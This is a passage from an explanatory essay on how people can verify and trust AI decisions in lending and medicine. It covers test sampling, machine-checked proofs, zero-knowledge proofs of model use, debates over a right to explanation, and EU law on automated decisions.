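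Requiring that there be no serious adverse events can't rule out rare ones. If the AI's prescriptions seriously harmed one patient in 1,000, there would still be a 61% chance that none of the first 500 was seriously harmed. The real risk is probably much lower for acne creams, so they are a sensible place to start. The same numbers would be much less reassuring for heart drugs.

Sampling in the third stage is mainly a way to notice change. Suppose the app issues 1,000 prescriptions a month, and a software update makes 2% of them faulty. A physician who reads 100 of them and catches half of the faults in those 100 has a 37% chance of finding nothing wrong that month. Reviewing every side effect would catch a cream that causes a bad rash, but not one that doesn't work. If the company changes the model, the earlier cases are evidence about the new version only if it behaves like the old one.

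The state also can't use arithmetic to decide how many faults are acceptable. *States split on regulating AI in medicine* (Tanner, 2026) quotes Brian Anderson, head of the Coalition for Health AI, asking whether 95%, 80% or 70% accuracy is good enough for a sepsis algorithm, and answering that we don't know.

People may disagree about what counts as a fault. In a separate Utah pilot, Doctronic's AI renews existing prescriptions. Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* describes a plan for physicians to review the first 250 patients in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards. If they found no faults in all 1,250, the upper limit on the fault rate would be 0.24%. The law firm Hooper Lundy notes that the incidents reported so far ranged from no risk to minor-to-moderate risk, judged against the supervising clinicians' decisions. But Tanner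 reports that in April the state's medical licensing board recommended suspending the program because it believes that a renewal requires a clinician to reassess the patient. If the board is right, a clinician who approves a renewal without reassessing the patient makes the same mistake as the AI, so comparing their decisions won't reveal it.

A patient in the third stage also has little evidence about her own prescription, since there is a 90% chance that no physician will look at it unless something goes wrong. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) describes a draft law that Utah officials published in November. Under the draft, a review would count as meaningful only if a licensed provider evaluated the output for that particular patient before it reached her and had the authority to change it. Checking a sample wouldn't count,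 nor would checking afterwards or giving a clinician too many cases to judge properly. Only the first of the acne pilot's three stages could qualify.

Patients also cannot treat the state's permission as a recommendation. The Utah Department of Commerce's contract with Nolla, *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), states that it is not an endorsement and forbids the company to advertise it as one.

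### Proofs that a small program can check

Testing always leaves some doubt about the next case, but a mathematical proof covers every case at once. Proofs can contain mistakes, though, and usually only a few specialists can find them. Proof assistants such as Lean address this problem by using a program to check the proof.

To use Lean, someone first writes the claim in a precise formal language. For example, "the sum of two even numbers is even" can be stated as "if m = 2a and n = 2b for some whole numbers a and b, then m + n = 2c for some whole number c." The proof has to supply c and justify the equation. Choosing c = a + b works, because 2a + 2b = 2(a + b) by a rule that Lean already has. Lean would reject a proof that used c = a × b instead, because there is no valid way to complete it.

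A part of Lean called the kernel does the final check. It confirms that every step of the complete proof follows from the axioms or earlier results by one of a small number of fixed rules. The kernel is small compared with the rest of Lean, so experts can inspect it closely. Other people have also written independent checkers that can examine the same proof. Every proof has to pass the same check, whether it came from a brilliant mathematician or an AI that nobody trusts.

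Checking proofs by computer became very useful in the autumn of 2026, when AI systems began producing mathematics faster than people could read it. On 6 October, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. The company withdrew three of them over a sign error, Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...* (October 2026). About 45% of the papers, or roughly 325, came with code that a computer can check, according to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (November 2026). For the other 400 or so, a reader who can't follow the mathematics has to rely on OpenAI or wait for experts.

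Tired human readers can miss a wrong sign, but Lean's kernel will catch it if it is in a step of the formal proof. If the wrong sign were in the formal statement, Lean would accept a proof of the wrong claim. People therefore still have to confirm that the statement means what they think it means.

This can be harder than it sounds. Lean's counting numbers can't be negative, so Lean defines 3 − 5 as 0 for them. It also defines 1 ÷ 0 as 0. These conventions are harmless to people who know them, but a claim that involves subtraction may not mean what a newcomer expects. A statement can also be true only because it applies to nothing. "Every applicant with a negative age gets a loan" is easy to prove if no such applicant can exist. Someone also has to check that the author hasn't added the desired conclusion as an axiom, which is easier because Lean can list the axioms a proof uses.

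Scott Aaronson, one of the two researchers who proposed the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, wrote in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (November 2026) that its proof has a Lean certificate, meaning a computer has checked it, and that human experts have gone through it and understood it. The startup Physical Superintelligence proved the conjecture in early November with a research system that ran a non-public Anthropic model and found the proof on the third day, according to The Quantum Insider's *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (November 2026). The result means that for yes-or-no questions about most random inputs, a quantum computer can't get by with exponentially fewer reads of the data than an ordinary computer needs.

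The certificate shows that the argument has no gaps, which is hard for people to guarantee. Experts can say whether the formal statement is the conjecture that people cared about, and one honest expert could do this by reading a page or so of definitions instead of the whole proof. The conjecture is, roughly, that if a low-degree polynomial always stays between 0 and 1 but varies a good deal, then at least one of its variables has a large influence on it. An earlier argument by Aaronson and Andris Ambainis connects this to quantum computers. A lay person who reads about quantum computers in the news has to trust someone about that connection, unless the formal proof covers it too.

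Proofs can also cover some properties of AI systems. The bank might want to prove that a higher income never raises anyone's estimated risk. Its small network has 400 units, each of which can be on or off, so there are more than 10¹²⁰ combinations. A solver can't check them one by one, but it can rule out large groups at once. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) did this in *Reluplex* for networks of 300 units that advise aircraft on how to avoid collisions, and some of the proofs took many hours. Large language models are far too big for this method.

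A proof of this kind cannot show that the decision to refuse the applicant a loan was sound. Whether she would have repaid depends on her future, which nobody can derive from axioms. A proof can establish only what people can state precisely, and the most important questions about a loan or a diagnosis are usually the hardest to state precisely.

### Proving which model made the decision

Even if an expert has tested the bank's model thoroughly, the applicant doesn't know whether the bank used that model on her. The bank might have switched to a cheaper model or shown the expert a fairer one. It could settle this by publishing the model, but it doesn't want competitors to copy the model or applicants to game it.

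A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Computer scientists often explain this with two balls, one red and one green, that look identical to a colour-blind friend. To prove to him that they differ, you let him hide them behind his back, choose whether to swap them, and show them to you again. You then say whether he swapped them. If the balls were the same colour, you could only guess, and you would be right half the time. If he repeated the test 20 times, your chance of guessing right every time would be less than one in a million. After enough rounds he is convinced that the balls differ, but he still doesn't know which one is red.

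For a loan decision, the procedure would work roughly like this:

1. The bank publishes a commitment, a short code calculated from all the numbers in its model. Nobody can work out the model from the code, and the bank can't feasibly find a different model with the same code.
2. When the bank scores an application, it writes the whole calculation as a long list of simple equations, mostly additions and multiplications.
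3. It encodes all the values in those equations as polynomials. If every equation holds, the polynomials satisfy a certain identity, and if even one equation fails, they don't.
4. The applicant's software tests the identity at a random point that the bank couldn't predict.

One random point is enough because two different polynomials of degree d can agree at no more than d points. If d is a million and there are 10³⁸ points to choose from, a false calculation has at most a 1 in 10³² chance of passing. The bank also mixes random numbers into the polynomials so that the values it reveals don't give away the model.

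The applicant wouldn't have to understand any of this. Her phone could check the proof, and if she didn't trust the bank's app, she could use one from a consumer group.

A proof takes much more computation to produce than to check. Haochen Sun and colleagues (2024) reported in *zkLLM* that they could prove a calculation by a language model with 13 billion parameters in under 15 minutes. The same calculation takes about a second or less without the proof, so the proof made it around a thousand times slower. *zkGPT* (2025) brought the time below 25 seconds for GPT-2, a much smaller model from 2019. Proofs have been getting faster to produce, but these figures suggest that proving every answer from a large chatbot would still take a great deal of computation. The bank's small network, with its 50,601 numbers, is about 250,000 times smaller than the model in *zkLLM*, so the computation needed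 would probably not be a good excuse for failing to provide a proof.

A valid proof shows only that the committed model produced this output from this input. It does not show whether the model is accurate or fair. If the model refuses everyone over 60, the bank can still prove that the model ran correctly each time. If someone mistyped the applicant's income, the proof will be valid for the wrong income.

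But the bank could prove more than the output alone. It could run the committed model on the applicant's file twice, once with her real age and once with a younger one, and prove that the model refused her both times. It could also prove a counterfactual such as "with 3,000 more income we would have accepted you". This would make it harder for a bank to hide an age limit behind a respectable reason, because the applicant could ask for proof that her age made no difference. The model might still use something closely related to age, such as the year she opened her first account.

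*FairProof* (Yadav et al., 2024) lets a company prove a fairness property of a small neural network without revealing the network. But people have to choose a definition of fairness first, and they disagree about which one to use. A model can give the same decision to any two people who differ only in age and still refuse older people far more often than younger ones.

Outsiders must also trust some of the technical work. Programmers can make mistakes when they turn a model into equations. The equations normally use whole numbers, so the proof is about a slightly rounded version of the model. Some proof systems also depend on a secret number that somebody must generate and then destroy, because anyone who kept it could forge proofs. Outsiders can inspect the software for mistakes, but they can't easily confirm that someone destroyed the number. A bank can avoid this problem by choosing a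 proof system that doesn't need a secret number.

### How much of the chain is left

Mathematical checks reduce the need to trust an expert the most, but they only cover narrow claims. Tests require more trust, but they address what the applicant wants to know.

| Check | What the applicant no longer has to take on trust | What somebody still has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Tested performance | That the model usually gets cases like the tested ones right | Whether her case is like them, what counts as a fault and how many are acceptable |
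| Machine-checked proof | That the conclusion follows from the axioms | Whether the formal statement means what people think |
| Zero-knowledge proof | That the bank used the model it committed to | Whether that model is any good and the input was correct |

Published tests and proofs work better together. Suppose a bank commits to a model in January. A university tests it on loans from several other lenders and publishes the results, including those for people who recently moved, alongside a code that identifies the model. In June, the bank refuses an applicant and gives her a proof containing the same code. She can then tell that the university tested the model used to refuse her, which she couldn't tell from an expert's signed letter.

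She would still have to trust that the university chose suitable loans and counted the defaults honestly. If the bank's rivals and a consumer group could rerun the test on the same loans, they would probably expose a dishonest count, so she would mostly be trusting the university's choice of loans. Judging that choice takes expertise, which no count or proof can replace.

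## Are people owed an explanation, or an assurance that someone competent has checked?

Few people who are refused a loan will ever rerun the bank's test or check its proof. They could instead rely on competent people to inspect lenders and punish bad ones, as diners rely on food inspectors. Some researchers think the public needs this kind of oversight for AI, and that explanations distract from it. Others think a bank owes its reasons to anyone it turns down, however good the inspectors are. The two sides have different mistakes in mind. Inspectors are better placed to find a fault that affects thousands of applicants, but an applicant can more easily notice that the bank has her circumstances wrong.

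### The case for assurance

*The Sanction of Authority* (Knowles and Richards, 2021) starts from the fact that the public does not choose AI, and describes ordinary people as subject to it rather than as its users. A company buying software can compare products and reject a bad one, but a loan applicant didn't pick the bank's model, may not know it exists, and can't make the bank drop it by distrusting it.

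Many researchers explain trust in AI with a theory about trust between colleagues. In this theory, people first judge someone's ability, goodwill and integrity, then decide whether to risk relying on them, and then act. Knowles and Richards argue that the public can't complete any of these steps. The applicant can't judge the model's ability, can't weigh risks she doesn't understand, and has no real choice to act on. She would also have to repeat the steps for the systems that price her insurance and sort her job applications.

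People already cope with this problem elsewhere. A patient in an unfamiliar hospital doesn't investigate the surgeon. She assumes that there are rules about who may operate, and that somebody enforces them. Sociologists call this institutional trust, or system trust. Knowles and Richards take their account of it from the sociologist Anthony Giddens, who divides the structure of an institution into three parts:

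| Part of the structure | In a hospital | In AI lending |
|---|---|---|
| Signification: signs that people know how to read | A white coat marks a doctor | A certificate whose meaning the public understands |
| Legitimation: norms, and visible penalties for breaking them | A medical board bars a dangerous surgeon | A regulator publicly orders a bank to stop using a biased model |
| Domination: the power to inspect and enforce, with limits on that power | Inspectors can enter the wards | Auditors can demand the model's records, and courts can overrule the auditors |

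The institution here is the whole set of rules and enforcers around AI. A person can trust it without trusting the bank, just as a patient can trust medical regulation without trusting a particular clinic.

Most people never see these structures directly. They judge the system by how its representatives, such as nurses and bank clerks, behave. Sociologists call this behaviour facework. A loan officer does it well by telling applicants that a regulator inspects the model and where they can complain. Knowles and Richards also list behaviour that damages trust, such as concealing harmful systems, making grand promises about AI, and letting every company certify itself.

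They want developers to document their systems for outside auditors, using agreed statistical evidence on matters such as fairness. They also want a collection of decisions, similar to case law, about which systems were acceptable, so that auditors treat similar systems alike. Members of the public would not have to read any of this, but they could still sue, and their lawsuits would add to the precedents.

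Knowles and Richards argue that explainable AI "has no direct role in promoting public trust". They even suggest that explaining a system's inner workings to the public would erode trust, because it implies that people need to understand the system to be safe from it. An airline that handed out engine maintenance records before take-off might have this effect on its passengers. But they also say that if a developer can't explain to the relevant experts how an AI reaches a decision, the AI should have no part in making it.

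Knowles and Richards didn't test whether explanations erode trust, and a later experiment on court rulings found that explanations increased it, at least for trust in a single decision. A more serious weakness is that their theory describes how trust grows, which can happen even where nobody has earned it. They reply that institutions which try to earn trust have to become more trustworthy, but that holds only if the public responds to signs that are hard to fake. A bank can easily put a badge on its website, but it can't easily fake a regulator's published order against a competitor. Even a record of penalties is hard to interpret, because a regulator that punished nobody last year may have found nothing wrong or may not have looked. The applicant would still need some reason to think that the auditors deserve trust.

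### Open reasons and a closed model

Harper and Weber (2023), in *Fiduciary Responsibility*, accept much of this argument but want institutions to tell the public more. They draw on a sociological theory of recreancy, an institution's failure to do what people depend on it to do. According to this theory, people accept a risky technology if they think it works, benefits the public, and is managed by an institution that behaves with integrity. The last condition is called fiduciary responsibility, a term also used for a trustee's duty when looking after someone else's money.

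Harper and Weber divide an automated decision into three layers: preparing the data, building the model, and interpreting and acting on its prediction. The first two can stay closed to the public, with documentation and audits by trusted experts, but the last should be open. In one of their examples, a specialist at a bank interprets the model's prediction about a loan applicant, perhaps using facts that the model didn't have, and tells the applicant the decision. The bank should say what it decided and why, which data it used, and what values guided its interpretation.

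Their main case is the Los Angeles Police Department, which used software to predict where crimes were likely. The public could not see how officers interpreted the predictions or acted on them, even though people, not software, were responsible for that part. The department could have explained it without revealing any code.

The proposal is attractive because institutions would explain the choices they understand best. But Harper and Weber are too optimistic when they suggest that a well-written interpretation can make up for a model that nobody can explain. A specialist who doesn't know why the model predicted a default can only guess at the reason, and the guess may be more convincing than the true explanation.

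### The case for an explanation

In 2009, Washington, D.C. introduced a model to identify poorly performing teachers and used its scores when deciding whom to fire. The model was complex and proprietary, and the fired teachers could not find anyone to explain their scores. Sarah Bax, a mathematics teacher, asked how the city could justify judging people by a measure it could not explain.

In *The Right to Explanation*, Vredenburgh (2022) tells this story and argues that Bax was entitled to an answer. She treats a right as a limit on what decision-makers may do, and thinks a limit counts as a right only if it protects an important and widely shared interest that is under threat, does so better than the alternatives would, and imposes a tolerable burden.

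The interest Vredenburgh has in mind is informed self-advocacy, people's ability to stand up for themselves within a system of rules. It includes having a say in the rules, planning ahead to meet them, and getting mistakes corrected. This matters most in institutions that have power over people who can't realistically leave. In Franz Kafka's novel *The Trial*, the state arrests and finally executes Josef K. without telling him the charge. He can't obey rules he doesn't know or appeal against a decision without knowing what it was about. Her argument applies equally to an opaque bureaucracy that doesn't use computers.

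She thinks people need two kinds of explanation. A normative explanation gives the rule and the main reasons for having it, so that people can object to the rule or to how somebody applied it. A causal explanation tells people what generally leads to the result they want, so that they can plan. Neither requires a tour of the model. The bank could write several different things to the applicant:

| What the bank could tell her | Type of statement | What she could do with it |
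|---|---|---|
| "Income and length of residence lowered your score the most" | How the model treated her file | Check those two entries first |
| "With 3,000 more income we would have accepted you" | Counterfactual | Apply again after a pay rise |
| "Building up savings makes people less likely to default, and our rules reward it" | Causal explanation | Start saving |
| "We count recent moves against applicants because moving often goes with an unstable income" | Normative explanation | Object that she moved to take a permanent job |
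| "An independent auditor approved the model in March" | Assurance | Find out who the auditor is |

The bank's reason for counting recent moves gives the applicant something to dispute, which a feature score does not. If the bank counts them only as a sign of unstable income, her permanent contract is a good answer. US lenders can name a factor without saying why it counts.

One objection is that an audit could give people evidence of unfair treatment without any explanation. Vredenburgh replies with the case of Kyle Behm, who applied for a series of low-skilled jobs for which he was qualified. All of them involved personality tests, and every employer rejected him. A friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest result. Behm had bipolar disorder, and his father, a retired lawyer, recognised possible discrimination and complained to the federal agency that handles such cases. Most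 people don't have a lawyer in the family who could do this. Someone who learns that an employer rejected her because of her credit score may not know that the employer uses it as a measure of trustworthiness, or that it is probably a poor one. Unless the employer explains why it uses credit scores, she has the evidence but can't see what is wrong.

Cost is the hardest condition for the right to explanation to meet. Explanations that everyone can follow may leave out what people need, detailed ones are useless to anyone who can't afford an expert, and tailoring each one to its reader would be expensive. Vredenburgh proposes that institutions describe their rules in general terms and that people have free access to experts. The right to explanation therefore also depends on experts, but they help the applicant use the explanation instead of asking her to accept a verdict.

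Her example of how much a general description can reveal is an algorithm that the Australian government used to find people who had been overpaid welfare benefits. It spread a person's yearly income evenly over the year. Suppose a fruit picker earns 2,000 a fortnight for half the year and nothing for the other half. The algorithm assigns her 1,000 in every fortnight, including those when she had no work and correctly claimed benefits, and so calculates that she owes money. Anyone with seasonal work can see the mistake once somebody describes the rule, without needing the code or the details of their own calculation.

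This example suits Vredenburgh's argument especially well because the rule was simple. For a neural network, she relies on techniques that build a simpler imitation of the model, and she describes such explanations as possible and easy to produce. They are easy to produce, but the tests of faithfulness showed that it is hard to confirm they match the model, and she says that false explanations are useless or harmful. Her argument is therefore much stronger for the rules the bank wrote, such as its risk limit and its choice of data, than for what the network does with the data.

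Seth Lazar defends explanation on democratic grounds. According to *Legitimacy, Authority, Democracy, Explanation, in Oxford Studies in Political Philosophy*, a summary by his research group, MINT, he argues that people at large must be able to know how others govern them and to challenge it if necessary. Citizens would then have a claim to the reasons behind a public authority's rules even if no mistake had harmed anyone.

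### Is there really such a right?

Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), in *No right to an explanation*, argue that in most cases people have no right to an explanation, whether of an individual automated decision or of a whole system. They conclude that such a right would be unnecessary, impossible to satisfy, or a worse way to get what people want than some alternative. They accept that an explanation is occasionally the only thing that would expose an unjustified decision, but think such cases are too rare to support a right. They also ask why automated decisions should need more justification than other policies that rest on equally complicated science.

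Suppose a bank refuses 10,000 people, and 100 of those refusals were caused by a mistake in the applicant's file, such as a mistyped income. An auditor who thoroughly checks 200 refusals at random will find about two of the mistakes. The other 98 or so people will get a correction only if they notice the mistake themselves. But if the model treats recent movers unfairly, the auditor can discover this by comparing thousands of results, while each mover sees only her own refusal.

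Karlan and Kugelberg have a good reply to the first half of this example. To find a mistyped income, people need only see the bank's data about them, not an explanation of the decision. A letter listing the entries that mattered would help them know where to look, but it isn't necessary. An explanation becomes necessary when the data are correct but the bank's reason doesn't fit the person, as with the applicant who moved to take a permanent job. She can't tell from a list of correct entries that she has something to object to.

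Cordasco and Véliz (*Journal of Business Ethics*, 2026) object to Vredenburgh's argument on different grounds. They argue that explanations help people advocate for themselves only if the explanations are true and can be independently checked. But decision-makers sometimes have to discover what they are looking for as they go. An employer who wants a head of research may learn what matters by meeting the candidates. If the employer had to fix its criteria in advance so that everyone could check its explanations, it would probably make worse choices. Cordasco and Véliz conclude that self-advocacy can't support a general right to detailed explanations, although legality, fairness or trust may support one in particular cases.

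This objection is weaker for lending, because the bank knows in advance that it wants borrowers who repay. It still has some force, because the bank doesn't know in advance which facts predict repayment. But Rudin's readable models were about as accurate as complex ones on similar data. Where this holds, the bank can give reasons that anyone can check and lose little accuracy.

The bank can also give reasons for a decision without explaining the whole model, if a person really makes the decision. *Accuracy is not all you need!* (2026) argues that what matters is being able to explain decisions, which is possible even when an opaque system supports them. It advises against systems that leave people only to check outputs. A credit officer who weighs the model's score together with the applicant's contract and savings can honestly say why the bank refused her, but one who approves whatever the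 model recommends can only invent reasons afterwards.

Decision-makers have little incentive to look for reasons that might embarrass them. In the experiment with real loans, participants whose pay depended on repayment avoided explanations that might reveal discrimination. Harvard's Digital Data Design Institute reports that this avoidance almost disappeared when the researchers replaced the demographic details with arbitrary ones, so the participants were not simply avoiding extra reading. This supports Vredenburgh's view that applicants should be able to demand an explanation rather than wait for one.

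### What people choose when they can't have both

In February 2019, two groups of 18 people, one in Manchester and one in Coventry, each met for five days to decide whether an AI should explain its decisions even if that made it less accurate. These were citizens' juries, in which members of the public hear from experts, question them and discuss the issue before voting. Van der Veer, Riste and colleagues (2021) report the results in *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making*.

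The jurors considered four uses of AI: diagnosing strokes, matching donated kidneys to patients, shortlisting job applicants, and deciding whether an offender could join a rehabilitation programme instead of facing prosecution. In each case they chose between three systems. System A explained its decisions fully but was less accurate than a human expert. System B was as accurate as the expert and gave a partial explanation. System C was more accurate than the expert and gave no explanation.

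| Use of AI | Chose A (full explanation) | Chose B (partial explanation) | Chose C (most accurate) | Thought it very or fairly important that individuals get an explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stroke diagnosis | 0 | 5 | 31 | 28% |
| Kidney matching | 1 | 2 | 33 | 36% |
| Recruitment | 7 | 20 | 9 | 67% |
| Criminal justice | 15 | 13 | 8 | 72% |

Jurors gave sensible reasons for treating these cases differently. A stroke patient needs the right treatment quickly, and doctors don't usually explain how they recognised the stroke. A rejected job applicant will apply elsewhere and wants to know what to improve. Jurors also doubted that there was a single best person for a job, so accuracy mattered less to them in recruitment. They worried more about biased data in recruitment and criminal justice than in stroke diagnosis.

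Neither jury discussed loans. A refused borrower seems closer to the job applicant than to the stroke patient, because she can change her circumstances and apply again. If so, most jurors would probably have wanted her to get at least a partial explanation.

The difference between medicine and the other uses may partly reflect which witnesses the jurors heard. In the medical cases, they included a patient waiting for a kidney and someone who supported stroke survivors. In the other cases, the witnesses were people who would use the systems, such as recruiters, and nobody spoke as a rejected applicant. The juries also disagreed about recruitment. In Coventry, 14 of the 18 jurors chose System B, while the Manchester jurors split evenly between the three systems.

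The votes for System C give Knowles and Richards less support than they seem to, because the jurors had information that the public usually lacks. The organisers told them how accurate each system was, and they had no reason to doubt it. In a real hospital, somebody has to establish that the unexplained system is better than a specialist, and patients have to believe it. The juries showed that many people will give up an explanation in return for proven accuracy, but not that they would do so if they had only a company's claim that its system was accurate.

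Nussberger, Luo and colleagues (2022) reached a similar result with larger samples in *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence*. They questioned 2,475 people in the United States and Britain across seven studies. When explainability involved no trade-off, participants rated it more than moderately important, even for accurate systems. They valued it most in high-stakes decisions, such as parole, and in decisions about who gets something scarce.

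The researchers then gave participants a slider that ran from a completely accurate AI that nobody could explain to a fully explainable AI that was not at all accurate. On average, people leaned towards accuracy. They leaned further when the stakes were high or the resource was scarce, which were also the situations in which they most wanted explanations.

The preference was modest, though. In the largest study, with 1,344 people, the average answer was about a quarter of a standard deviation from the middle of the slider, and the stakes made very little difference. Nussberger and colleagues also told participants that a more accurate AI makes fewer mistakes, which may have made accuracy sound better.

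Neither the juries nor these surveys asked people who they would trust to check an AI. That question matters more for Knowles and Richards's argument than how people weigh accuracy against explanation. Someone who prefers the accurate system might trust a public regulator to confirm its accuracy but not an auditor paid by the bank.

### Do fewer appeals show deserved trust?

In November 2026, researchers from University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin announced an experiment on explanations in court. Their ResponseSource press release, *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, reports that 859 British adults imagined a court had ruled against them with the help of AI. Some read how the AI worked in general, some read how it had reached its recommendation, and others got no explanation. They all answered on seven-point scales.

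| What participants rated | No explanation | With an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence that the process was reliable | 2.82 | 4.22 |
| Emotional confidence in the process | 2.72 | 3.60 |
| Intention to appeal | 5.26 | 4.46 (how the AI worked) or 4.33 (how it reached the recommendation) |

This is evidence against the claim that public explanations erode trust. Knowles and Richards could answer that they meant trust in AI regulation as a whole, and that receiving such letters over a lifetime might affect people differently from imagining one ruling. But nothing in the experiment suggests that people thought the explanation meant they had to police the system themselves. Many seem to have taken it as a courtesy. Feeling respected accounted for 61% to 72% of the link between explanations and trust.

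Respect is a good reason to explain a decision, and people who lose a case deserve that respect as much as those who win. But feeling respected tells a person little about whether the court got the case right. Participants could not tell whether the imagined ruling was correct, so the experiment couldn't test whether their extra trust was justified.

Much of the drop in intention to appeal seems not to have depended on the merits of the ruling. The general account of how the AI worked reduced that intention by 0.80 points, almost as much as the account of the recommendation itself, which reduced it by 0.93. The general account is the same for every litigant, so it can't help anyone work out whether the court judged them rightly.

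A fall in appeals can be good or bad news. Suppose a bank refuses 1,000 people, 100 of them wrongly, and 40% of both the rightly and the wrongly refused appeal, making 400 appeals. The bank then starts to explain its refusals. If the explanations merely reassure people, 30% of each group might appeal. Total appeals would fall to 300, and appeals from people wrongly refused would fall from 40 to 30. If the explanations help people judge their own case, 25% of the rightly refused and 60% of the wrongly refused might appeal. Total appeals would then fall to 285, but appeals from people wrongly refused would rise to 60.

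| What the bank sends | Appeals against the 900 sound refusals | Appeals against the 100 unsound refusals | All appeals | Share of appeals that are justified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 360 | 40 | 400 | 10% |
| An explanation that only reassures | 270 | 30 | 300 | 10% |
| An explanation that helps people judge | 225 | 60 | 285 | 21% |

If every justified appeal succeeds, the informative explanation gets 20 more people a loan they should have had, while the reassuring one leaves 10 more without one. A manager who looked only at the total number of appeals would be pleased with either explanation, because both reduce it by at least a quarter.

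The share of appeals that succeed would show whether explanations mainly discourage people with bad cases, as long as whoever hears the appeals can recognise a mistake. A court or bank could test this cheaply by sending explanations to a random half of the people it decides against, then comparing the two groups' appeals. If the people who received explanations appealed less often but succeeded at the same rate, the explanations would have discouraged people with good cases as much as people with bad ones. In the experiments on lay people, persuasive explanations of wrong answers had much the same effect.

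### What European law requires

The European Union's main privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), gives people both an explanation and someone to check on their behalf. Article 22 gives them a right not to have a machine alone make decisions that affect them legally or in a similarly significant way. Exceptions include decisions that are necessary for a contract or that the person explicitly consents to. In those cases the company must at least let people ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Article 15 entitles them to see their data and to receive "meaningful information about the logic involved".

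For years, lawyers disagreed about whether the GDPR gave people a right to an explanation. It mentions such a right expressly only in a recital, an introductory passage that helps courts interpret the law but isn't binding. Lawmakers had removed it from the binding articles, as van der Veer and colleagues noted in 2021.

A dispute over a phone contract settled the question. An Austrian mobile operator refused a customer, whom the court calls CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found her not creditworthy enough. When she asked how the agency had reached this result, it told her that it had given equal weight to certain social and demographic data about her, and sent her a score that suggested her credit was very good. An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that this did not explain the decision, but the agency provided nothing more,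 and Vienna's city authorities declined to enforce the ruling.

CK went back to court, and the judges in Vienna appointed an expert to work out what the agency had to disclose. The expert's list included her data, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to each factor, and the ranges within which different data got the same value. The expert also wanted the agency to list the scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that CK could check this information. The judges then asked the EU's highest court how much of this the GDPR required.

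In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that Article 15 gives people a genuine right to an explanation. A company must describe "the procedure and principles actually applied" to someone's data, in a form that is concise and easy to understand. Neither a complicated formula nor a description of every step would meet this standard. The complexity of the system doesn't excuse the company from explaining it. The court suggested that a counterfactual explanation could be enough, which would tell people how far different data would have changed the result.

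The ruling therefore requires reasons that a person can use, not a full account of the model's workings. Its emphasis on what the company "actually applied" also rules out the respectable but false reason that a dishonest bank might give, though CK might not be able to detect such a reason. The Viennese judges had asked whether people must receive enough information to verify an explanation, and the Court did not adopt their expert's list as a general minimum. It did say that Dun & Bradstreet must explain why the score it sent CK differed from the assessment that led to the refusal, but most people won't have a contradiction like that to point to.

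The ruling also does not oblige a company to defend its principles. A bank could truthfully tell the applicant that she would have got the loan if she had not moved house, without saying why moving should matter. That would help her plan, but it would not give her the normative explanation that Vredenburgh thinks people need to challenge a rule.

The second half of the judgment is about trade secrets, and it relies on checking by a competent authority. Austrian law generally denied people access to information if disclosing it would reveal a company's trade secrets. The Court of Justice of the European Union held that EU law doesn't allow such a blanket rule. A company that wants to keep something secret must show it to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the company's interests against the person's and decides how much the person may see. According to the Court's own summary,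 *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the same applies to data about other people.

This arrangement is close to what Knowles and Richards want, since an official with legal powers examines what the applicant can't. But the official's task is narrower than an audit. The Viennese judges had asked whether the authority should also verify that the company's information was accurate, and the Court mentioned only the balancing of interests in its answer. An official could therefore decide that a formula should stay secret without testing whether its predictions are accurate.

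The GDPR's rules on automated decisions also have a gap, because they cover only decisions based solely on automated processing. A bank might try to avoid the rules by having an officer sign every refusal. An earlier ruling about the German credit agency SCHUFA partly closes this gap. Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains that a credit score itself counts as an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. If the officer really weighs other evidence, the score may fall outside the rule.

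Article 86 of the EU's AI Act goes further, because it also covers decisions that people make with the help of AI. It applies to most uses the Act lists as high-risk, including assessing people's creditworthiness. Someone who is significantly harmed by such a decision can ask the organisation that made it to explain the AI's role and the decision's main elements. The article applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide this right, so it adds most in cases the GDPR misses, such as when the officer considers the score along with other evidence.

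The AI Act provides this right in addition to checks on the system itself, including technical documentation and human oversight. However, developers of credit-scoring systems mostly assess their own compliance before selling them, although public authorities can inspect the systems later. Knowles and Richards warned against relying on this kind of self-certification.

Applicants will have to wait for much of this. The Act's rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed them just before that date. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as credit scoring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules. Article 86 is separate from the postponed duties in the text of the Act, so lawyers could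 argue that it already applies. But it depends on a system's status as high-risk, and a bank could reply that that status has no legal effect before December 2027. Until then, the GDPR is the safer basis for an applicant who wants an explanation.

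## Who checks the auditors?

In Europe, an authority or a court can examine trade secrets that a refused applicant may not see, and Knowles and Richards would have her rely on auditors similarly. Either way, she has to trust whoever does the examining. An inspector could check the auditors, but would need checking too.

The regress looks less hopeless if we treat it as a problem of institutional design. Auditors don't need to be perfectly honest if a false report would probably be discovered and would harm them more than it benefited them. The chance of discovery depends on what auditors can see, who pays them, and who else could catch a false report.

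### What an audit covers

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes two jobs for auditors of companies that develop the most capable AI systems. They verify a company's claims, for example that it ran a certain safety test, and they judge its systems and practices against a standard, such as a law or the company's own policy.

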